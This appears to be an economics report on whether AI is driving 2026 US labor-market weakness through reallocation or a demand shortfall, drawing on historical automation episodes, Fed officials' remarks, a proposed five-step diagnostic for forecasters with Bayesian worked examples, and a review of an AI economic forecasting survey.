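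Daly changed her mind during the year. In June she thought that tariffs, energy and food, not AI, were behind the rise in inflation (Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation up or down*). By October she was warning that demand from AI could spread beyond high-end chips before supply caught up, which would prolong the energy shock (Brown and Irwin (2026), in *SF Fed president*). In November she described a "technology-driven growth boom". According to a German news report, *Fed-Mitglied Daly warnt, dass KI die Inflation anheizt, und erwartet weitere Zinserhöhungen* (2026), she said there was no doubt that AI had fueled price pressure and that she expected further rate increases.

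Vice Chair Philip Jefferson also said that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, and he called the timing and scale of the productivity gains uncertain (EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026)). He went further than Cook, saying that if AI permanently raises productivity growth, firms will want to invest more, and their demand for funds could keep interest rates higher even after inflation falls.

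Warsh had earlier argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without inflation, which could justify lower rates. His November remarks gave more attention to the risks of job losses and an investment bust, but did not mention AI's effect on inflation. He and Jefferson could both be right about productivity and still disagree about rates. If the gains arrive before people expect them, capacity grows ahead of demand and prices weaken, as Warsh had hoped. If companies and shareholders expect the gains and spend in advance, demand grows ahead of capacity. The investment boom of 2026 looked more like the second case.

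On November 12, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026), Governor Barr revisited the scenarios he had described in February and discussed how AI might affect inequality.

The October minutes show that some officials wanted another rate increase immediately, and that a few who voted to hold thought it a close call. By mid-November investors put the odds of a quarter-point increase in December at about 92%. Olu Sonola of Fitch Ratings called the November payroll report, released later, "a shocker" but expected the Fed to give more weight to the unemployment rate.

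## What past technology episodes showed

Fed officials and economists also argued in the 1930s, the early 1960s and the early 2000s about whether machines or weak spending had put people out of work. Later data show fairly well who was right each time. Two other episodes, the mechanization of telephone exchanges and the computer boom of the late 1990s, involved a lot of reallocation without a general slump.

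### The 1930s: a new phrase during a collapse in spending

The economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment". In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he used it to mean the unemployment that follows when people discover ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, points out that Keynes distinguished this from unemployment caused by temporary economic breakdowns. On the essay's first page, however, Keynes blames the distress of 1930 on both kinds of problem, citing "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes" and a world banking system that kept interest rates too high.

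Many Americans in the 1930s preferred to blame unemployment on machines. In the winter of 1932–33, newspapers heavily covered Technocracy, a movement of engineers who thought machines had made the wage system unworkable. As late as January 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the country had not yet found work for the surplus labor that industrial efficiency had created.

Output and prices during the Great Depression supported the diagnosis of a demand shortfall. Between 1929 and 1933, US output fell by more than a quarter and consumer prices by about a quarter, so total spending in dollars fell by nearly half. Unemployment rose from about 3% to about 25%. If machines had been the main cause, the economy would have produced more with fewer workers. Economists at the time could see that prices and factory production were falling, but the government had no estimates of national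 income until 1934.

Technology improved quickly in the 1930s, which the economic historian Alexander Field has called the most technologically progressive decade of the century. This progress helps explain why unemployment was still about 14% in 1937, when output had regained its 1929 level. The labor force had grown by about 10% in those eight years, and each hour of work produced more. Technology had raised the spending needed to employ everyone, and spending had not kept up.

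Unemployment fell to about 1% in 1944, but that is weak evidence because the armed forces had taken more than 11 million people by then. The postwar years are better evidence. Unemployment stayed near 4% even though the military released about 10 million people between 1945 and 1947 and employers were still using the machines of the 1930s.

### The automation scare of the early 1960s

US unemployment was 2.9% in 1953, 4.3% in 1957 and 6.7% in 1961. It was higher at each business cycle peak than at the one before. Computers were spreading through factories and offices, and the press predicted that they would put millions out of work.

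William McChesney Martin, then chairman of the Fed, thought the unemployment was structural. According to Time's *The Economy*, he told Congress that it was concentrated among less skilled workers in farming, mining, transport and manufacturing. He recommended retraining and warned that large-scale stimulus would cause inflation. Walter Heller, chairman of President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed weak business and wanted the government to stimulate spending. Arthur Burns, who had held Heller's job under President Eisenhower, also thought the problem was mostly cyclical. Time's *State of Business* reports that Burns expected unemployment to fall to 4% within 15 to 18 months of a good upturn, without stimulus. Unemployment did not fall to 4% until the end of 1965.

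Charles Killingsworth, a labor economist at Michigan State University, became the best-known critic of the Council. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979) restates his argument that the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labor away from people with little schooling. Their unemployment rate had been rising while the rate for better-educated workers fell. He accepted that weak demand was part of the problem, but expected a big stimulus to cause shortages of skilled workers, and so inflation, before unemployment fell to 4%.

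The Council relied on a test that resembles today's comparisons of exposed and less exposed workers. Edward Kalachek and other congressional staff used data for 1948 to 1957 to estimate the unemployment to expect in each occupation and industry at a given national rate. If automation was to blame, unemployment in the vulnerable groups should have been above that level by 1960, but in most of them it was below. Killingsworth complained that the study tested something nobody believed, since he had never said that structural unemployment suddenly surged in 1957. His objection is fair, because if the twist had been under way since the war, the 1948 to 1957 data already included some of it, and Kalachek would have counted that part as normal.

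Growth figures gave the Council better support. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), calculated that output had grown by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% from 1953 to 1960, while labor force growth had sped up from 1% to 1.5%. It concluded that an extra 0.4 points of output growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that faster growth would not have raised output per worker. Okun estimated during the same debate that each extra point of output lowers unemployment by half a point, which implies that about 0.75 points would have been needed. Both numbers are small compared with the 2.8-point slowdown in growth. Inflation was also only a little above 1% a year in the early 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of employable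 people.

President Johnson signed a tax cut in February 1964 that eventually amounted to $13 billion. Unemployment fell from 5.4% to 4.1% by the end of 1965 and averaged 3.8% in 1966. In August 1964, when automation was still a popular explanation for unemployment, Congress set up a commission to study it. The rate was already down to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

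The commissioners included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and the leader of the auto workers' union. They concluded that weak demand had caused the high overall unemployment and that technology had helped determine who was unemployed. In their words, "technology eliminates jobs, not work." They still took displacement seriously, and their recommendations included public jobs for the long-term unemployed, an income floor, help with moving to other regions and a national computer system to match people with vacancies.

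### Whether the 1964 tax cut settled the argument

Many economists thought it had. Killingsworth replied that they were giving the tax cut credit for the Vietnam War. The unemployment rate fell by 2.1 points between early 1964 and its low in 1969, and he divided the fall as follows:

| Influence | Reduction in unemployment by 1969, points |
| --- | --- |
| War: young men drafted or staying in college | 0.9 |
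| People in government job programs, newly counted as employed | 0.5 |
| Changes to the official definitions in 1967 | 0.2 |
| Everything else, including the tax cut | 0.5 |

By these estimates, unemployment would otherwise have stayed near 4.9%. But the estimates are for 1969, and unemployment had already fallen by 1.3 of the 2.1 points by the end of 1965, when the buildup in Vietnam was just beginning. The war contributed much less to this early fall, although the new way of counting people in job programs was already in use.

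Killingsworth also treats the war as the opposite of a demand stimulus, although it was partly one. He reports that defense industries accounted for about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. Those jobs went to the kind of worker Martin had considered structurally unemployed, so a lack of orders had been keeping at least some of them out of work. These figures don't show whether a general rise in spending would have helped those workers as much, because military orders went straight to the industries that employed them.

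Inflation is a better guide to how much of the unemployment was slack. It was below 2% in 1965, even as unemployment approached 4%, so Killingsworth's prediction of early bottlenecks was wrong. As unemployment fell further, inflation rose to about 3% in 1966 and more than 5% in 1969. The Congressional Budget Office now puts the natural rate for the mid-1960s at about 5.5%, which would mean there was little slack left when Johnson signed the tax cut. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the low inflation of 1964 and 1965. The demand diagnosis was right about most of the rise in unemployment since 1953, but slack probably didn't account for the whole fall to 3.4%.

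Killingsworth's point about the less educated has also held up better than his forecast. Employment of men with little schooling declined even during the boom of 1965 to 1969. *Automation and the State*, an essay published in Commentary at the time, similarly noted that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for displaced workers.

The largest displacement of the period happened on farms. According to the commission, the number of farm owners and workers fell by about 3% a year, from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, because output per hour rose by 5.7% a year and farm output by only 1.4%. Yet national unemployment was below 3% in 1953. A very large reallocation can therefore coexist with low unemployment when spending is strong. Many farm workers still did badly, and the commission thought too many had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

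### Telephone operators

National data can also miss a sudden loss of jobs in one occupation. In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the U.S. telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that adopted the switches at different times to separate the effect of the machines from that of the Depression, which hit nearly every city at once.

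Although most operators' jobs in those cities disappeared, women who came of age after the change were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been. Employment grew in clerical jobs that required some skill and in service jobs that required less, including new kinds of work. But when Feigenbaum and Gross linked individuals between censuses, they found that women who were already operators were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working.

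The unemployment rate would not have shown most of this harm, and total employment among young women would have looked reassuring. The researchers could see it only because they followed the same people for ten years.

The payroll studies of AI show the reverse pattern so far, with weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs and little change for workers already in them. The technology may explain the difference. AT&T replaced a whole task at once and then needed few operators of any age, while a firm that buys AI can keep its experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. If AI systems take over whole jobs, current workers could face what the operators did. The history is more encouraging for beginners, who found other work in the 1920s and 1930s. But the census was taken only once a decade, so these results could miss several bad years for a cohort between counts.

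### The computer boom of the late 1990s

Workers had plenty of reason to worry about computers in the mid-1990s. Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* came out in 1995, and the *New York Times* ran a long series on corporate downsizing the following year. Many economists worried instead about inflation, which they expected to rise as unemployment fell below their estimate of the natural rate, near 6%.

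Neither fear came true at the time. Output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and nearly 3% a year in the late 1990s. Unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000, and inflation excluding food and energy gradually slowed from about 3% to about 2%. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Fed, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in productivity to the production and use of computers.

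In this "churn with growth" case, employers were meanwhile cutting more than 7% of private jobs in a typical quarter and creating about 8%. Both rates were 5.5% in early 2026.

The dip in hours that studies by Gali and by Basu and colleagues found after technology improvements is hard to see in the late 1990s, because spending was growing so quickly. Companies were buying computers and telephone equipment, rising share prices encouraged households to spend, and Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, resisted colleagues who wanted higher interest rates in 1996. He suspected that official statistics were understating productivity growth, and he was right that it was accelerating.

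A forecaster applying the price-and-quantity test would have read strong output and falling inflation as a sign that productivity was growing faster than spending, and might have expected job losses. The forecaster would have been right about productivity but would have underestimated how much the boom was adding to spending. High vacancies and rising pay would have corrected that mistake.

Some of the low unemployment of the late 1990s depended on a boom that could not last. When investors gave up on internet companies, business investment fell and the country went into recession in March 2001. The period therefore gives grounds for optimism about how fast productivity growth affects employment while demand is strong, but it is weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. The AI boom of 2026 resembles that period in its investment, but productivity growth is slower and far fewer people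 are changing jobs.

### The jobless recovery of 2001 to 2003

The 2001 recession ended in November, according to the committee of economists that dates US recessions. By June 2003, output was 4.5% above its low, but employment was still falling. The Congressional Research Service discussed weak demand, faster productivity growth, a higher natural rate of unemployment and structural change as possible explanations.

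In *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?*, Groshen and Potter (2003) argued that it had. They compared employment growth in about 70 industries with the average, both during the recession and in the year after it. They classed an industry as cyclical if it did worse than average in the recession and better afterwards, and as structural if it did worse in both periods or better in both.

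Structural industries, which kept shrinking or growing after a recession ended, had about half of all jobs in the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s. Their share was 57% in 1990–91 and 79% in 2001. After the 2001 recession, for instance, communications and electronics companies kept shrinking while mortgage lenders kept growing. Groshen and Potter also found that temporary layoffs, in which employers expect to call people back, had almost stopped contributing to unemployment. If most of the unemployed needed a job at a new employer, hiring would naturally recover slowly.

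The method has a weakness that the two-sector economy from the discussion of Lilien's index makes easy to see. In the slump year, services grew by 1% and manufacturing shrank by 4%, so manufacturing did 2.5 points worse than average. The next year could go either way:

| Year after the slump | Services, relative to average | Manufacturing, relative to average | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
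| Output grows 2 points faster than trend | −0.5 | +0.5 | Every job in a cyclical industry |
| Output grows at its trend rate | +1.0 | −1.0 | Every job in a structural industry |

Each industry has the same long-run trend in both rows. Only the strength of the recovery differs, and it moves the structural share from zero to 100%. Output grew by nearly 8% during 1983 but by about 2.5% a year in the 2001–2003 recovery, so a weak recovery alone could have produced much of the jump to 79%. Groshen and Potter acknowledged that later data might show the jobless recovery to be only a slower adjustment than usual.

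The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) replied within months that shifts between broad industries did not adequately explain the weak job growth. Daniel Aaronson, Ellen Rissman and Daniel Sullivan of the Chicago Fed examined several measures of reallocation in a longer 2004 article and found little support for the structural explanation. But Claire Reicher of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy later classified the early 2000s as one of a handful of large reallocation episodes, along with the mid-1970s and the Great Recession.

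Both sides were probably partly right. Manufacturing lost about 3 million jobs between 2000 and early 2004 and never got them back, so there was a lot of reallocation. Trade with China was one cause, so structural change need not come from technology. But unemployment behaved as it does in a demand shortfall. Vacancies fell from almost one per unemployed person at the end of 2000 to about one for every three by mid-2003. Inflation fell so low that the Fed worried about falling prices. After the Fed cut its interest rate to 1%, employment began to grow in late 2003, and unemployment fell from 6.3% to 4.4% by the end of 2006.

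Groshen and Potter's own article cited the new JOLTS survey, in which layoffs, new hiring and vacancies all declined slightly in 2002. They took this to mean that employers were creating too few jobs, and suggested uncertainty and weak financial markets as reasons. By Abraham and Katz's vacancy test, the fall in vacancies also counted against reallocation as the main cause.

The later recovery does not fully support the demand-shortfall explanation either. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo found that the housing boom hid much of the damage from manufacturing's decline by employing people who would otherwise have been out of work. When house prices collapsed, some of that damage became visible and contributed to the debate of 2009 to 2012 about structural unemployment. Low interest rates had helped displaced workers get jobs, but many of those jobs depended on a bubble. AI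 data centers might similarly provide electricians and builders with jobs that depend on a boom.

### Routine jobs disappear in recessions

In work first circulated in 2012, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu gave a reason reallocation and a demand shortfall are so hard to tell apart. They studied routine occupations, such as assembly work, filing and bookkeeping, in which people follow set procedures and machines have been replacing workers for decades. Jaimovich and Siu found that almost all the job losses in these occupations since the mid-1980s happened in or around recessions, and that the jobs did not come back afterwards. They calculated that without these losses, the recoveries since 1990 would not have been jobless.

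Gaggl and Kaufmann (2012) reached a similar conclusion after finding breaks around 1990 in how groups of occupations behave over time. Without these breaks, employment would have recovered much more strongly after each of the next three recessions.

Suppose a company has 100 clerks, and better software makes one more clerk unnecessary each year. Dismissing people is expensive and unpleasant, so the company does nothing while business is good. Six years later, a recession cuts its orders and it dismisses ten clerks. When orders recover, it rehires four. On the day of the layoffs, outsiders can't tell which jobs will return, and the managers may not know either. The software eliminated six of the jobs for good, but all ten people lost their jobs in the same month because of the recession.

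Stronger demand can make reallocation easier even where it can't prevent it. More spending could have let the company shrink the department through retirements, and it would have given anyone who did leave more vacancies to apply for, though it would not have preserved the six workers' jobs forever.

Some economists doubt that the timing is evidence about technology. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan found that middle-skill jobs had always been more cyclical than others, partly because so many are in construction and manufacturing. Abraham and Katz's objection to Lilien applies here too. But cyclical sensitivity explains why these jobs disappear in a recession better than why they don't come back, so Jaimovich and Siu's finding holds up fairly well.

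If firms still wait for a recession to cut jobs that software can already do, the low layoffs of 2022 to 2026 are less reassuring than they look, because there was no recession in those years.

### Speed and office work

Firms can install AI more quickly than most of these technologies. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching with a machine built in the 1880s. Operators did more than connect calls, and the company had to redesign much of its business around the machines before it could do without the operators. Frank Lynn, in a study for the 1966 commission, estimated that the time from a discovery to its first commercial use had shrunk from 37 years early in the century to 14 after the Second World War. Edwin Mansfield found in a second study that half of the firms in an industry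 might take 1 to 15 more years to adopt the technology. Chatbots reached offices far sooner, though companies may take as long as AT&T did to reorganize around them.

The speed of a decline matters because an occupation can shrink slowly through retirement alone. If an occupation's workers are evenly spread between the ages of 22 and 65, about 2.3% retire each year. Farm employment shrank by about 3% a year, which was too fast for retirement alone. An occupation that halved in five years would shrink by 13% a year, and most of the people leaving would need another job.

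The second difference is where workers could find other jobs. White-collar occupations grew from 35% of employment in 1947 to 44% in 1964. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes fears in the 1960s that computers would do secretarial work and replace managers, but office employment kept growing. The commission attributed much of the white-collar growth to education, finance, insurance, health and business services. Those industries took in many of the young people who might once have worked on farms, and clerical jobs took in many of the young women who might once have been operators.

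Bookkeeping, insurance and business services are now among the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Past displacement mostly moved people toward office work, so it provides little evidence about what happens when office work shrinks. Health care and skilled trades are the obvious alternatives, but many of those jobs require licenses or long training, and a displaced accountant might have to accept much lower pay to start again.

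### Which indicators were right early

The scorecard judges each indicator by what a forecaster could have concluded during the episode, or from data published soon after.

| Indicator | Pointed the right way | Misled, or missed the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output and inflation together | 1930s; early 1960s; 2001–2003 | Late 1990s: suggested job losses that did not come |
| Vacancies | Late 1990s; 2001–2003 | Telephone operators: too small a group to affect the total |
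| Productivity growth | Late 1990s | 1930s and 2001–2003: fast growth made a demand shortfall look technological |
| Shifts between industries | Farm decline after 1947 | 2001–2003: a weak recovery looked structural |
| Share of layoffs that are temporary | 1970s and early 1980s | 2001–2003: employers had stopped using them, even in a slump |
| Comparisons between groups of workers | Telephone operators, but only decades later | Early 1960s: both sides found support in them |

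## How a forecaster should read early data

Every indicator in the scorecard of past episodes misled someone at least once, often because they read it in isolation. The five steps below put the indicators in order, starting with the explanations that are easiest to check. AI comes last because a story about AI can fit almost any change in the labor market. The steps are this report's own proposal. No central bank or statistical agency uses them, and nobody has tested them on past data.

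### Step 1: check labor supply and the quality of the data

Even professionals reacted differently to the November 2026 jobs report, in which payrolls fell by 6,000 and unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) quotes Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union calling the report "shocking", while Lindsay Rosner of Goldman Sachs Asset Management thought the labor market remained solid.

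The labor force had shrunk by 178,000 that month. If those people had kept looking for work without finding any, unemployment would have been about 4.1%, the same as in October. The fall in the rate is therefore no evidence that hiring had improved. Even the 178,000 is doubtful, because the household survey's margin of error for a one-month change in the labor force is several hundred thousand people.

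The first estimate of each month's payrolls leaves out businesses that reply late, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it twice and then corrects the whole series once a year. In the November report, it cut its September and October figures by a combined 78,000 jobs, or an average of 39,000 a month. The average gain over the previous year was 67,000 a month, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), so a revision of that size would reduce a typical month's gain to 28,000.

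Whether a gain of 28,000 jobs is weak depends on the break-even rate. If that rate is 50,000 a month, the revision turns a good month into a weak one. If it is 10,000, the month was good both before and after the revision. So a forecaster should settle on a range for the break-even rate before the report comes out.

The November loss of 6,000 jobs will change too. The first and third estimates typically differ by about 50,000 jobs, so it could easily become a gain of 44,000 or a loss of 56,000. A forecaster who would diagnose those two outcomes differently should wait for the third estimate.

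### Step 2: find out whether hiring or separations moved

If 1.2% of employed people become unemployed each month and 28.8% of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at 4.0%. It would rise to 4.5% if the separation rate rose to 1.36% or if the job-finding rate fell to 25.5%. The Bureau publishes the monthly flows needed to tell these two causes apart.

One month of flow data is rarely enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If the survey can follow 1,500 unemployed people from one month to the next, chance alone could move the job-finding rate by about 3 points between two months, nearly the whole 3.3-point drop in the example. Comparing three-month averages reduces this margin to just under 2 points but delays the answer.

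Flows into and out of unemployment also help a forecaster predict the unemployment rate, even without knowing why it is changing. If the rate is 4.2% and the current flows would eventually bring it to 4.5%, it should cover more than two-thirds of that gap within four months, provided the flows don't change.

When separations jump, a forecaster should look for a recession or a few large layoffs. A lower job-finding rate has many more possible explanations, including reallocation, a demand shortfall and a hiring freeze.

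### Step 3: ask whether the change is common or concentrated

A forecaster needs to know whether a group did worse than it normally does when the whole economy weakens. Suppose national unemployment rises by 0.5 points, and programmers' unemployment normally rises 0.6 times as much as the national rate. Programmers' unemployment should then rise by 0.3 points. If it rises by 0.8 points, the other 0.5 points need a separate explanation. Because programmers and similar workers are a small group, that extra half-point adds only 0.02 points to the national rate.

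In November the Bureau found little change in any major industry, which looks more like a broad stall than a collapse in one place. But industry data are a crude way to look for AI's effects, and occupation data may be too. *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 article by the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz on their blog, Money and Banking, cites work by Simon and co-authors. They found that AI has so far mostly changed what people do within their jobs, with less movement between occupations.

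### Step 4: check vacancies, then output and prices

A forecaster should start with vacancies, which are reported monthly and distinguish reallocation from a demand shortfall better than any other single series. If vacancies have fallen, output and prices help show whether spending has weakened or employers have merely become reluctant to hire.

Changes in output are a safer guide than estimates of how far output is below capacity. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared estimates of that gap made at the time with today's estimates for the same quarters. Over 111 quarters the average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the original estimate had the wrong sign. From 2002 to 2014 the original estimates consistently overstated slack, by 1.5 points on average.

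Today's estimates aren't definitive either. The low unemployment and low inflation of 2019 suggest that the slack of the early 2010s was larger than the revised figures imply. This makes the level of the gap even less useful for diagnosis. The same article cites economist Athanasios Orphanides's finding that real-time errors in the change in the gap were about a tenth the size of errors in its level.

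AI investment makes the output figures harder to interpret. By early 2026, investment in computing equipment, software, and research and development was contributing about one percentage point to annual growth, just short of its 1999 peak. Some of the equipment was imported, so the effect on American output was smaller. A forecaster should check whether output is still growing reasonably well after excluding both this investment and the related imports. If it isn't, spending may be weak in the rest of the economy despite the growth in total output.

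### Step 5: only then ask about AI

The strongest evidence for an AI effect would be a fall in hiring that is larger than normal for the business cycle, concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, and worse at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't. The fall should also have begun after AI could do the work in question.

A forecaster should apply the same tests to rival explanations. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be slowing hiring because of high interest rates and inflation. That would be enough to explain a broad stall in one month, but a persistent gap between workers exposed to AI and other workers would need a further explanation.

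If the forecaster finds a broad demand shortfall in Step 4, AI could still have started it through layoffs or an investment bust. They can then be fairly confident about the diagnosis and the effect of a rate cut while still being unsure of the cause.

### The signs side by side

The table shows which way each indicator usually moves under four explanations. The lag is the time between the end of the month or quarter and the first estimate.

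| Indicator | Reallocation | Demand shortfall | Weak labor supply | Hiring freeze | Release lag | Typical revision | Main false signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up slowly | 1 week | Small, yearly | Falls when people stop looking |
| Payroll growth | A little below break-even | Far below break-even | Low, but near break-even | Below break-even | 1 week | About 50,000, then a yearly correction | An outdated break-even rate |
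| Job-finding rate | Down in shrinking fields | Down for nearly everyone | Steady or up | Down, most for newcomers | 1 week | Small, but the data are noisy | More long-term unemployed people in the mix |
| Separation rate | Up in shrinking fields | Up, mostly early on | Steady | Steady or down | 1 week | Small, but the data are noisy | Temporary layoffs |
| Gaps between industries' growth | Wide and lasting | Wide, then reversed | Little change | Little change | 1 week | Follows payrolls | Some industries are always more cyclical |
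| Inflation | Steady or up | Down | Steady or up | Little change | 2 weeks | Almost none | Tariffs and energy |
| Output growth | Steady | Weak | Slower | Steady at first | 1 month | About 0.6 points by the third estimate | An investment boom |
| Job openings | Steady or up | Down | Steady or up | Down | 5 weeks | About 100,000, sometimes far more | Advertisements that employers are slow to fill |
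| Job creation and destruction | Both up | Creation down, destruction up | Creation down | Creation down, destruction steady | 7 months | Small, yearly | Misses staff replaced within a workplace |

No single row of the table is enough to identify an explanation. Reallocation and weak labor supply have similar effects on vacancies and inflation but different effects on unemployment. A demand shortfall and a hiring freeze both reduce vacancies, so the forecaster has to use layoffs and output to tell them apart.

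The indicators published soonest are the least useful for identifying causes. On December 4, 2026, a forecaster had the unemployment rate for November, job openings for October and job flows only up to March. A forecaster diagnosing November that day had to rely on October job openings and would need to check the diagnosis in January.

### A worked update

A forecaster can combine the evidence using Bayes' rule. She starts with a probability for each explanation (the prior) and estimates how likely the new data would be if that explanation were true (the likelihood). She then multiplies the two for each explanation and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the updated probabilities.

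Suppose unemployment has risen by half a percentage point while vacancies have held steady. The priors and likelihoods here are illustrative. "Neither" includes a hiring freeze, a surge of new job seekers and bad data.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the data | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reallocation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 56% |
| Demand shortfall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7% |
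| Neither | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.27 | 100% |

The probability of a demand shortfall drops from 20% to 7% because steady vacancies are hard to reconcile with one. Reallocation becomes the leading explanation, but there is still a 44% chance that it's wrong.

The likelihoods are guesses, so the forecaster should see what happens when she changes them. If she raises the chance of the data under a demand shortfall from 0.1 to 0.2, the probability of reallocation is still 52%. If she instead lowers their chance under reallocation from 0.5 to 0.3, reallocation falls to 43% and "neither" becomes the most likely explanation at 48%. Her conclusion depends mostly on how confident she is that vacancies would hold up during reallocation. That is uncertain, because employers may post fewer jobs when vacancies become harder to fill.

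The 56% is the probability of reallocation from any cause, including trade, a housing bust or a change in government spending. If the forecaster thinks AI would be the main cause in half of those cases, the probability of reallocation caused mainly by AI is 28%. To get the total probability that AI is responsible, she would then add the chance that it caused a demand shortfall or a freeze.

### Counting the same evidence twice

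Suppose the forecaster next reads that the Beveridge curve has shifted outward. It is tempting to update again, since an outward shift is a classic sign of reallocation. But the curve is a plot of unemployment against vacancies, which she has already used. Here is the effect of applying the same likelihoods repeatedly:

| Times counted | Reallocation | Demand shortfall | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
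| Once | 56% | 7% | 37% |
| Twice | 77% | 2% | 21% |
| Three times | 90% | 0.5% | 10% |

She would end up at 90% having learned nothing after the first step.

A forecaster should ask how likely new data are under each explanation, given what she already knows. Once she knows that unemployment is up and vacancies are steady, an outward shift in the Beveridge curve is nearly certain under all three explanations. If its likelihood is 0.95 under each, observing it doesn't change their probabilities.

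Output is different because it can still surprise her. Suppose it has kept growing steadily, and that, given the earlier data, she would expect this with probability 0.7 under reallocation, 0.2 under a shortfall and 0.6 under neither. Her probability of reallocation rises from 56% to 62%. The gain is modest because steady output is mainly evidence against a shortfall, which she had already nearly ruled out.

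Most pairs of labor figures are only partly independent of each other. The Fed studies of worker flows all rely on the household survey. The two main surveys of employers are also linked, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts hires and separations in JOLTS so that the difference between them follows payroll growth. The job-flow data and the yearly correction to payrolls both come from unemployment insurance records. A forecaster can test a second figure by asking whether it would still hold if the first turned out to be wrong. If it wouldn't, it deserves little or no extra weight.

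News coverage makes the problem worse. On December 4 a forecaster could read a dozen articles about weak November payrolls, all based on one number from one survey.

### What existing forecasts assume

Published forecasts of AI's effect on unemployment rarely state whether they predict reallocation or a demand shortfall, so a forecaster reading them often has to infer this from the method.

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Unlike Barr's scenarios, which describe AI's effects on the labor market, theirs describe only what AI can do by 2030. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47%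 to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10% chance in this survey and 20% in a separate panel surveyed in February 2026. The researchers think the difference could reflect either the timing or who took part.

The table gives the median economist's forecasts for 2030.

| | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
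| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Median 10th to 90th percentile for unemployment | 3.0% to 7.8% | 3.5% to 9.9% |
| Participation rate | 61% | 59% |
| GDP growth, yearly | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, yearly | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, compares the 6% unemployment rate with the rates above 7% that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But an economy with that rate and output growing by 3.3% a year is very different from the economy of 2010. The price-and-quantity test would need an inflation forecast to classify the 6% scenario, and the survey's published results don't cover inflation, vacancies or worker flows.

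The figures for rapid progress also aren't quite consistent with each other. If the adult population grows by 0.5% a year, the participation and unemployment forecasts imply that employment shrinks by about 1% a year. With output per hour growing by 3.2%, GDP would then grow by roughly 2.2%, not 3.3%, unless people worked much longer hours. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the 6% as part of a worked-out scenario.

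The survey leans toward reallocation in other ways. Nearly all of its economists specialize in AI or in long-run growth and technological change. Its main labor measure is participation, which the researchers chose partly because it varies much less over the business cycle than unemployment does. In their written reasons, economists often mentioned discouraged workers and people whose skills had become obsolete. The survey also asked about six policies, including retraining, a universal basic income and a tax on AI's electricity use. Retraining, a remedy for reallocation, had the most support among economists, at 72%. Each policy came with a tax to pay for it, and none was a cut in interest rates or a stimulus financed by borrowing, so the results can't show how many economists would have preferred a remedy for weak spending.

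Karger and colleagues also broke down the uncertainty in economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030. About 81% of the variance was each economist's own uncertainty within a given scenario for AI progress, and another 15% came from economists disagreeing about the same scenario. Differences between scenarios accounted for less than 4%, partly because economists thought rapid progress unlikely. So even perfect knowledge of how fast AI will improve would barely narrow these forecasts, but evidence about how the labor market responds to AI would narrow them more.

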